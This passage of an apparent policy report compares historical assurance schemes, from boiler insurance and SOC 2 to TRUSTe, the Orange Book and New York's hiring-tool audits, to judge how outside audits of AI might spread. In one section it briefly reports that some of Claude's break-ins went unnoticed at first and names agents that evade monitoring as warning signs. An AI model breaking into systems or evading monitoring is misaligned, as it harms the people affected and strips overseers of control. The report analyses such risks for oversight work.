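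A 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute and the security company Imperva is consistent with Verizon's figures. eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) reports that 64% of compliant organisations had suffered no breach of card data in two years, compared with 38% of the others. Compliance may not explain the whole gap, because well-run companies may be both more likely to comply and less likely to lose data. In the same survey, 88% of the practitioners questioned did not agree that compliance reduced breaches, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*. PCI DSS probably prevents some thefts, but nobody has measured how many.

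### SOC 2 and business software

SOC 2 grew out of an effort to reduce duplicate audits of suppliers. As companies handed their payroll, billing and data processing to outside suppliers, each customer's auditors wanted to inspect the supplier's controls. CLA's *Frequently Asked Questions About SAS 70 Versus SSAE 18 and SSAE 16* explains that these requests strained the suppliers. In 1992, the American accountants' institute now known as the AICPA issued a standard called SAS 70, which let one auditor examine the supplier and write a report that every customer's auditor could use.

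SAS 70 covered only controls that affect financial statements. Customers of the early cloud companies cared more about whether strangers could read their data, so they began asking for SAS 70 reports that covered this too. The main alternative was for each customer to send its own questionnaire. The AICPA complained that companies were misusing the standard, according to The Progressive Accountant's *AICPA Updates SAS 70 for the Cloud*. In 2011, the AICPA introduced SOC 2, which covers security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accurate processing of data. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) presents it as a chance for accountants to sell a new service that customers had long wanted.

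The supplier pays for the SOC 2 report and decides which of its services and which of the five subjects the report covers. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the supplier has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results. A customer who sees only the words "SOC 2" on a website doesn't know which type of report the supplier has, or whether it covers the product on offer.

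No law requires most software companies to get a SOC 2 report, but corporate purchasing departments made it routine in about fifteen years. Clarence Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, calls the report the de facto sign of trust in business software and says that buyers tend to relax and move on once they have it.

If buyers don't read the report, suppliers have little reason to pay for a good one. *Delve*, published in March 2026 by the anonymous writer DeepDelver, accuses the compliance start-up Delve of producing fake evidence and sending customers to auditors who rubber-stamped reports. The company denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the reports and that what critics call pre-filled evidence was only standard templates. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if the accusation is accurate,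 hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls or tests. Oliver had not verified the claims but takes them seriously, and argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a box-ticking exercise.

There seems to be no good public study of whether companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches than similar companies without them. The clearest benefit is that suppliers get fewer questionnaires, which is what they originally wanted. When accountants sell AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2, it has the same benefit and the same lack of evidence.

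### Who could force the issue in AI

The table separates whoever made the checks routine from the conditions that made them practical.

| Case | What made checks routine | Standard | Visible failure | Repeat buyers | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors, then a stock exchange; law last | Informal until the 1930s | Fraud or bankruptcy, often years later | Companies, every year | About 15,000 certified accountants in 1933 |
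| Boilers (US) | Insurers, then state law | First full engineers' code in 1915 | Explosion | Factory owners, at each renewal | Thirteen insurers after fifty years |
| Electrical goods | Fire insurers, then building codes and retailers | Written by UL, product by product | Fire or electric shock | Manufacturers with goods in production | One main laboratory, with over 300 staff in 1922 |
| Card payments | Contracts with card networks | PCI DSS, from 2004 | Stolen card data | Shops, every year | Firms approved by the industry's council |
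| Business software | Corporate customers | SOC 2 criteria of 2017, revised in 2022 | Data breach, if anyone notices | Suppliers, usually every year | Existing accounting firms |

In most of these cases, another organization could deny a company something it badly needed. An exchange could refuse a listing, a fire insurer could refuse cover, and a card network could stop a shop from taking cards. Large corporate customers can similarly refuse to buy from a start-up that sells AI agents, which is why AIUC-1 resembles SOC 2 in its early years.

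No private body has that kind of hold over a frontier developer. Insurers might gain some if developers needed their cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require frontier companies to have explicit insurance for AI risks to win public contracts. This would apply the Hartford company's idea, but only to losses small enough to insure. The British experience suggests that the required cover would have to be large enough for the insurer to care.

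### A stable standard

Company audits and boiler inspections both spread for decades before anyone settled on a common standard. When the SEC began to require audits, it left the definition of good accounting largely to the profession. This history weakens the argument that AI audits must wait for agreed assessment standards, which are still at an early stage. A common standard mainly helps readers compare reports and lets a legislature or purchasing department write a requirement in one line.

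Some parts of an AI standard can also be more stable than others. The criteria for SOC 2 have changed little since 2017, even though software companies constantly update their products, because the criteria cover matters such as who has access and how the company handles incidents. An AI standard could have similarly stable criteria for protecting model weights or logging incidents. Tests of what a model can do become outdated faster. METR's hardest tasks could no longer measure the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, so a test written into a standard today might be useless within a year.

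### Failures that people can count

Boiler explosions were hard to miss and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. At the British rates of the 1860s, an insurer with 10,000 boilers could expect two to five explosions a year, so it could soon tell which designs and owners were dangerous. An insurer of AI customer-service agents could learn just as fast from false answers and leaked data, if customers report them.

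Assessors get no such feedback on the worst risks from frontier models, because no catastrophe has happened yet. Even serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed, as some of Claude's break-ins did at first. Assessors must therefore rely on warning signs, such as dangerous abilities in tests or agents that evade monitoring, without knowing how often these lead to real harm. Company audits show that assurance can spread even if failures take years to surface, but in such cases the evidence that it works stays weak for a long time.

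### Buyers who come back

Steady demand pays for an assessor's staff and tools. Boiler owners renewed their insurance policies every year, and listed companies publish annual accounts whether or not anything has changed. AI developers have even more reason to return to an assessor, since they release major models every few months and update products in between. AIUC-1 already works this way for application developers, with yearly renewals and quarterly tests.

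Frontier developers also come back often, but on their own terms, and METR doesn't charge for much of its work. In 1917, UL gave up the insurers' money and relied on manufacturers' fees, which worked because manufacturers needed its label. If METR relied on developers' fees today, developers could stop using it. A legal duty such as the one in Illinois would give frontier assessors their first customers who can't go without an assessment, although each developer could still choose a different assessor.

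### Enough assessors

Accounting already had a large workforce when audits became mandatory. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* counts about 15,000 certified public accountants in the United States in 1933, and the major national firms existed by then. SOC 2 could also use accounting firms that already knew how to examine a supplier. AIUC-1 benefits from the same firms, so a shortage of assessors is unlikely to hold back application developers for long.

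Frontier AI is closer to UL's position in 1894, with a small group of specialists inventing the tests as they go. UL took 28 years to grow from four people to more than 300. Frontier developers can't wait that long, but there are also very few of them. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff for eleven weeks. If a broad company-wide audit needed ten times as many people all year round, the six developers in the White House accord would need about 150. That is a large part of the few hundred people who did this kind of work full-time in January 2026, many of whom work for governments or are busy with other research. The field could probably manage these audits, but it couldn't yet give each company a second team to check the first.

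## Cases in which outside assurance stayed small or lost its meaning

The accountants' institute AICPA launched an outside check for shopping websites fourteen years before it introduced SOC 2, but very few websites bought it. TRUSTe, a privacy seal from the same period, sold much better but became a poor guide to which websites deserved trust. Government evaluations of computer security and New York City's audits of hiring tools also fell well short of what their creators intended.

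### WebTrust, a seal that few websites bought

The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust in autumn 1997. An accountant examined an online shop's practices, such as how it handled orders and customers' details, and a shop that met the criteria could display a seal. The Journal of Accountancy reported that nearly half of online users in studies commissioned by the AICPA said an accountant's seal would make them more likely to buy.

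The AICPA's president predicted more than 400 WebTrust seals within a year, and the institute announced that more than 1,500 accountants had trained to offer the service. Six years later, Accounting Today's *Sons of WebTrust?* counted 41 sites with the seal, though some never seemed to display it. By the time Accounting Today published *WebTrust*, the number had fallen to 16 and the AICPA had removed the seal from its own website.

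Accounting Today attributes the low uptake of website seals to credit cards, which limited what shoppers could lose. Shoppers risked little by using a site without a seal, so the site lost few sales. Banks and card companies bore much of the loss from stolen card numbers, and they later addressed it through the PCI DSS security standard. The AICPA's studies had asked people whether they would welcome a seal, but people can easily say yes to that and still buy from shops without one. Surveys that ask AI buyers whether they want outside assurance should be read with the same caution.

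There was little evidence that the WebTrust seal raised sales. One early client told the Journal of Accountancy (1998) that its online transactions had risen by 50% since the seal went up, but online shopping was growing quickly anyway. The work was also unfamiliar. The same article compares a first WebTrust engagement to a first financial audit at a firm where nobody has done one.

Barrett and Gendron (2006) argue in *WebTrust and the “commercialistic auditor”* that the accounting profession's leaders saw WebTrust mainly as a commercial opportunity. That would help explain why they trained so many accountants before they knew whether anyone would pay for it.

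Two offshoots of WebTrust did better. One is an audit of certification authorities, the companies that issue the digital certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. By 2001, Microsoft required this kind of assurance from these authorities, and CPA Canada still runs the programme. The other is SOC 2. The AICPA merged WebTrust into a broader set of "Trust Services" criteria and later built SOC 2 on them. In both cases, the companies that wanted the report could turn a supplier away.

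### TRUSTe, a seal that many websites bought

TRUSTe, whose co-founders included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, certified websites' privacy practices. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed private seals such as TRUSTe's as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites by January 2006.

TRUSTe's privacy seal was fairly easy to get. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed their own practices. At first, TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. It relied mostly on user complaints to find violations, but concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

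Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether certified sites were more trustworthy than others. He used data on about half a million of the most popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware, and it checked for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to bad sites. Edelman classed a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

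| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal, a competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller but still significant among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

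A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation is that a lenient seal is worth most to sites with something to hide. He also found that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% eight years later. This trend is less certain than the main result, because he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. Well-known members such as Microsoft and eBay gave the seal a good reputation, and visitors could take years to notice that newer members were less reliable.

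The study has two weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor's tests covered things TRUSTe did not promise to check. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still keep to its privacy policy. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, but it means the study measured sites more against what visitors assumed than against what TRUSTe certified.

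TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of the paper came out, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe may have somewhat improved its members while still attracting worse-than-average sites. An AI certificate could likewise improve the companies that buy it and still mislead customers who use it to choose between products.

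The competing seal, BBBOnLine, was more informative, but websites preferred the easier one. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its members did slightly better than other sites, though with only 287 of them the difference could be due to chance. The extra checks created a backlog, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote. It then closed the programme to new applicants.

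TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checks it had promised. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped annual reviews of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public that every company got one. The agency also accused it of calling itself a nonprofit after it had become a business. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated and said the company had done most of its reviews.

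The payment came to less than $200 per missed review, a small fraction of the highest yearly fee. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. Customers had no easy way to discover the missed reviews, and the order came more than eight years after the first of them.

### The Orange Book

The US government tried a much more demanding kind of assurance for computer security. Defence agencies wanted to buy commercial computers that could keep secret files from users without clearance. In 1983, a centre within the National Security Agency published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators examined each product and placed it in a class, from C1 at the bottom to A1 at the top.

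*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what went wrong. Lipner had reviewed drafts of the criteria and knew many of the people involved. The centre expected companies to start at class C2, which required individual logins, access controls and records of who did what, and then move up to the B and A classes. Those classes required the system itself to stop classified information from reaching people without clearance, even if a user tried to share it.

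Few companies earned the higher security ratings. By 1990, the centre had completed 20 evaluations in seven years, and only two general-purpose operating systems had reached class B2 or higher. Commercial customers did not need the stronger controls and would not use them. Even in a navy experiment, a message system built on the underlying security model proved almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few people wanted to buy it.

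Companies also found evaluations hard to predict. An early draft had named RACF, an IBM security product, as likely to be rated C2. The evaluators gave it only a C1, apparently because it did not keep data from deleted files out of new ones. The Orange Book required little paperwork for the lower classes, but evaluators came to demand detailed design documents. Some companies hired contractors to write documents that their engineers never used.

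The government then used its buying power through a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The centre completed 56 evaluations from 1991 to 1998, including 17 in 1994. Some were repeat evaluations of the same product, but the increase suggests that companies will accept an assessment if a large customer insists on it and their existing products nearly meet the standard.

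### The Common Criteria

Other countries set up their own evaluation schemes, so a company selling abroad might have to go through evaluation twice. In the late 1990s, the United States and several allies replaced these schemes with an international standard, the Common Criteria. Each member accepts certificates issued by the others. Private laboratories took over the testing. In the US scheme, the company chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated the price, and government staff checked the laboratory's work.

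Companies needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Laboratories put the cost of a low-level evaluation, which took four to six months, at $100,000–170,000. Evaluating an operating system might cost $300,000–750,000 and take one to two years.

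Suppose a company releases a new version of its software every 12 months. If it starts preparing for certification on release day, then spends six months on documents and a year on testing, it gets the certificate after 18 months, six months after the next version came out. A frontier AI developer that releases a major model every 110 days would have released about five more models in those 18 months.

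Daniel Kent, who worked on federal sales at the network equipment maker Cisco, said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months, that six would be ideal, and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. In a GAO survey, ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the list of such products lacked the latest versions. Companies could shorten the delay by starting an evaluation before a product's release, or by asking evaluators to check only the changes in a new version.

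Defence and intelligence agencies kept buying evaluated products because, from July 2002, federal policy required them for national security systems, with some exceptions. The US list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, when 142 more were under evaluation. Other agencies could choose whether to buy them, and six of the 24 agencies GAO surveyed had bought none.

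A company that sold mainly to businesses or households had no such reason to pay for a certificate. Its customers wanted new features soon, and few asked for one. The certificate showed only that a product met the security claims in a document the company had written itself, much as an Illinois auditor will check an AI developer against the developer's own safety framework.

It is unclear how much safer the evaluations made products. Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven companies GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed software. But a company could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Nobody had collected data on the flaws and fixes, partly because of confidentiality agreements between companies and laboratories.

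In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said the scheme was sound but "not cost-effective". Lipner writes that independent researchers who looked for weaknesses in commercial products from the late 1990s onwards showed that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. Smith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations* describes a similar failure in a related US scheme for encryption products. In 2009, researchers discovered that many encrypted USB drives that had passed the scheme shared the same fatal flaw.

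The members of the Common Criteria gave up most of the detailed design reviews. In 2014, the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would instead test specific features against narrow, fixed requirements. This made evaluations easier to repeat, but assessors would no longer look for problems that nobody had listed in advance. AI assessors make the same trade-off when they replace an open-ended investigation with a standard test.

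### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these cases to current AI policy, because it requires outside audits of AI. It took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

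The main figure in the audit is the "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 150 women, and passes 80 men and 45 women to the next stage. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 for women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

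Under the "four-fifths rule", an old rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Publication was meant to let applicants avoid biased employers and give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a test of how well this worked. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits the way an applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers, mostly drawn from those that had hired Cornell graduates, and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

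The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have made their audits too hard to find. The students would also have missed notices sent only to applicants, because they did not apply. The law's definition also gives employers a lot of discretion, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

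For example, the law requires an audit when an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviewers 30% each, but not when it gives all three equal weight, even though the software is the same and may reject many of the same people. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

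Some employers reacted by avoiding the tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others did something similar. This might protect applicants from a biased tool, but the people who replace it can also be biased, and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

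Publishing an audit could also be riskier than ignoring the law. The fine is $500–1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, even though auditors said many tools on the market did worse.

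### What the published audits were worth

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The results look less favorable than those in the earlier, smaller collection, since 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The law requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports found from 2023 had a matching report for 2024.

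Missing data made many of the results unreliable. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants, all women, had not stated their sex. The true ratio for women would be 0.56 if the tool rejected them all and 1.19 if it passed them all. Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that people who withheld their details resembled those who gave them.

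Some audits gave almost no information about how an employer treated applicants. The rules let auditors combine data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that contained little or none of its own data. The rules also allowed artificial test data when real data were scarce, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

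The city's enforcement was also weak. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. New York State's Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same number and found 17 possible violations, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

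New York City has promised to improve enforcement, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out the bias audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement. More inspections would help catch employers that plainly ignore the law, but an employer could still avoid an audit by giving its tool slightly less weight in its decisions.

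### All the cases compared

| Case | Driver | Cost and time relative to the product cycle | Quality of the standard | Penalty for going without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors, a stock exchange, then law | Yearly audit of yearly accounts | Informal at first | Cheaper shares; later, no listing | Routine, though major frauds still slip through |
| Boilers (US) | Insurers, then states | Low yearly cost for long-lasting equipment | Insurers' own, then an engineers' code | No insurance; later, illegal | Routine; effect on safety hard to isolate |
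| Electrical goods | Fire insurers, codes, retailers | One design test serves many identical goods | Specific to each product | No cover, approval or shelf space | Routine; strict enough to fail many products |
| Card payments | Card networks | Yearly check, with lapses in between | Detailed | Fines or no card payments | Routine assessment, patchy compliance |
| Business software (SOC 2) | Corporate customers | Yearly; criteria change slowly | Stable, but the supplier sets the scope | Lost contracts | Routine; effect on breaches unknown |
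| WebTrust | Accountants hoping for demand from shoppers | Heavy work for a first engagement | Professional criteria | Almost none | 41 sites after six years |
| TRUSTe | Websites wanting to look trustworthy | Up to $7,999 a year; little checking | Weak | Almost none | Over 1,500 sites; seal a poor guide |
| Orange Book | Defence agencies | Slow and costly | Demanding, but open to dispute | Some lost federal sales | 76 evaluations in 15 years |
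| Common Criteria | Government buyers | Often longer than a version's life | Detailed, but based on the company's claims | Lost national security sales | A lasting niche |
| Local Law 144 | City law | Yearly, even if the tool changes sooner | Narrow formula, no pass mark | Fines that were rarely a threat | Few published audits |

The penalty for going without an assessment best explains adoption. In all the cases where assessment became routine, that penalty was serious. Two schemes provide stronger evidence than a comparison of different industries, because the penalty changed while much else stayed the same. WebTrust failed with shoppers but lasted among certification authorities after Microsoft required it. Orange Book evaluations became more common after federal agencies had to buy C2 products.

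A legal duty alone doesn't create that kind of penalty. Local Law 144's fines were larger on paper than anything TRUSTe's customers faced. But an employer could often decide that the law did not apply and expect nobody to check, whereas the card networks knew exactly which shops took cards.

Slow evaluations help explain why the Common Criteria stayed niche. They don't explain why WebTrust failed, because shoppers had little reason to care about even a current seal. SOC 2 shows that assurance can be routine even for products that change quickly.

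The quality of a standard seems to affect what assurance is worth more than how widely it spreads. Company audits spread before accountants had agreed on common rules, and TRUSTe spread with very weak ones. BBBOnLine had stricter rules and stayed small. UL was also strict but spread with the backing of fire insurers. Where buyers can't tell strict assessors from lenient ones and don't bear the losses from mistakes, an assessor that adopts a better standard may lose customers.

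These ten cases can't show how much each factor matters, because several factors usually occur together. Common Criteria evaluation was slow, and most commercial customers had little interest in it, so nobody can say whether a three-month evaluation would have sold widely. Powerful buyers may insist on checks mainly where checks already work, in which case some of the success attributed here to buyers would be due to the quality of the checks. Visible harm may also have contributed to some of the successes.

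The cases are also famous or well documented rather than a random sample, and a seal that vanished after six months would probably have left nothing to study. Half of these schemes became routine, but that share can't be used to estimate the odds that assurance will become routine in AI. Such an estimate would require a list of assurance schemes drawn up when they started, before anyone knew which would last. The results are also hard to rank, because a scheme can reach nearly every company and prevent little harm, or serve a few buyers well.
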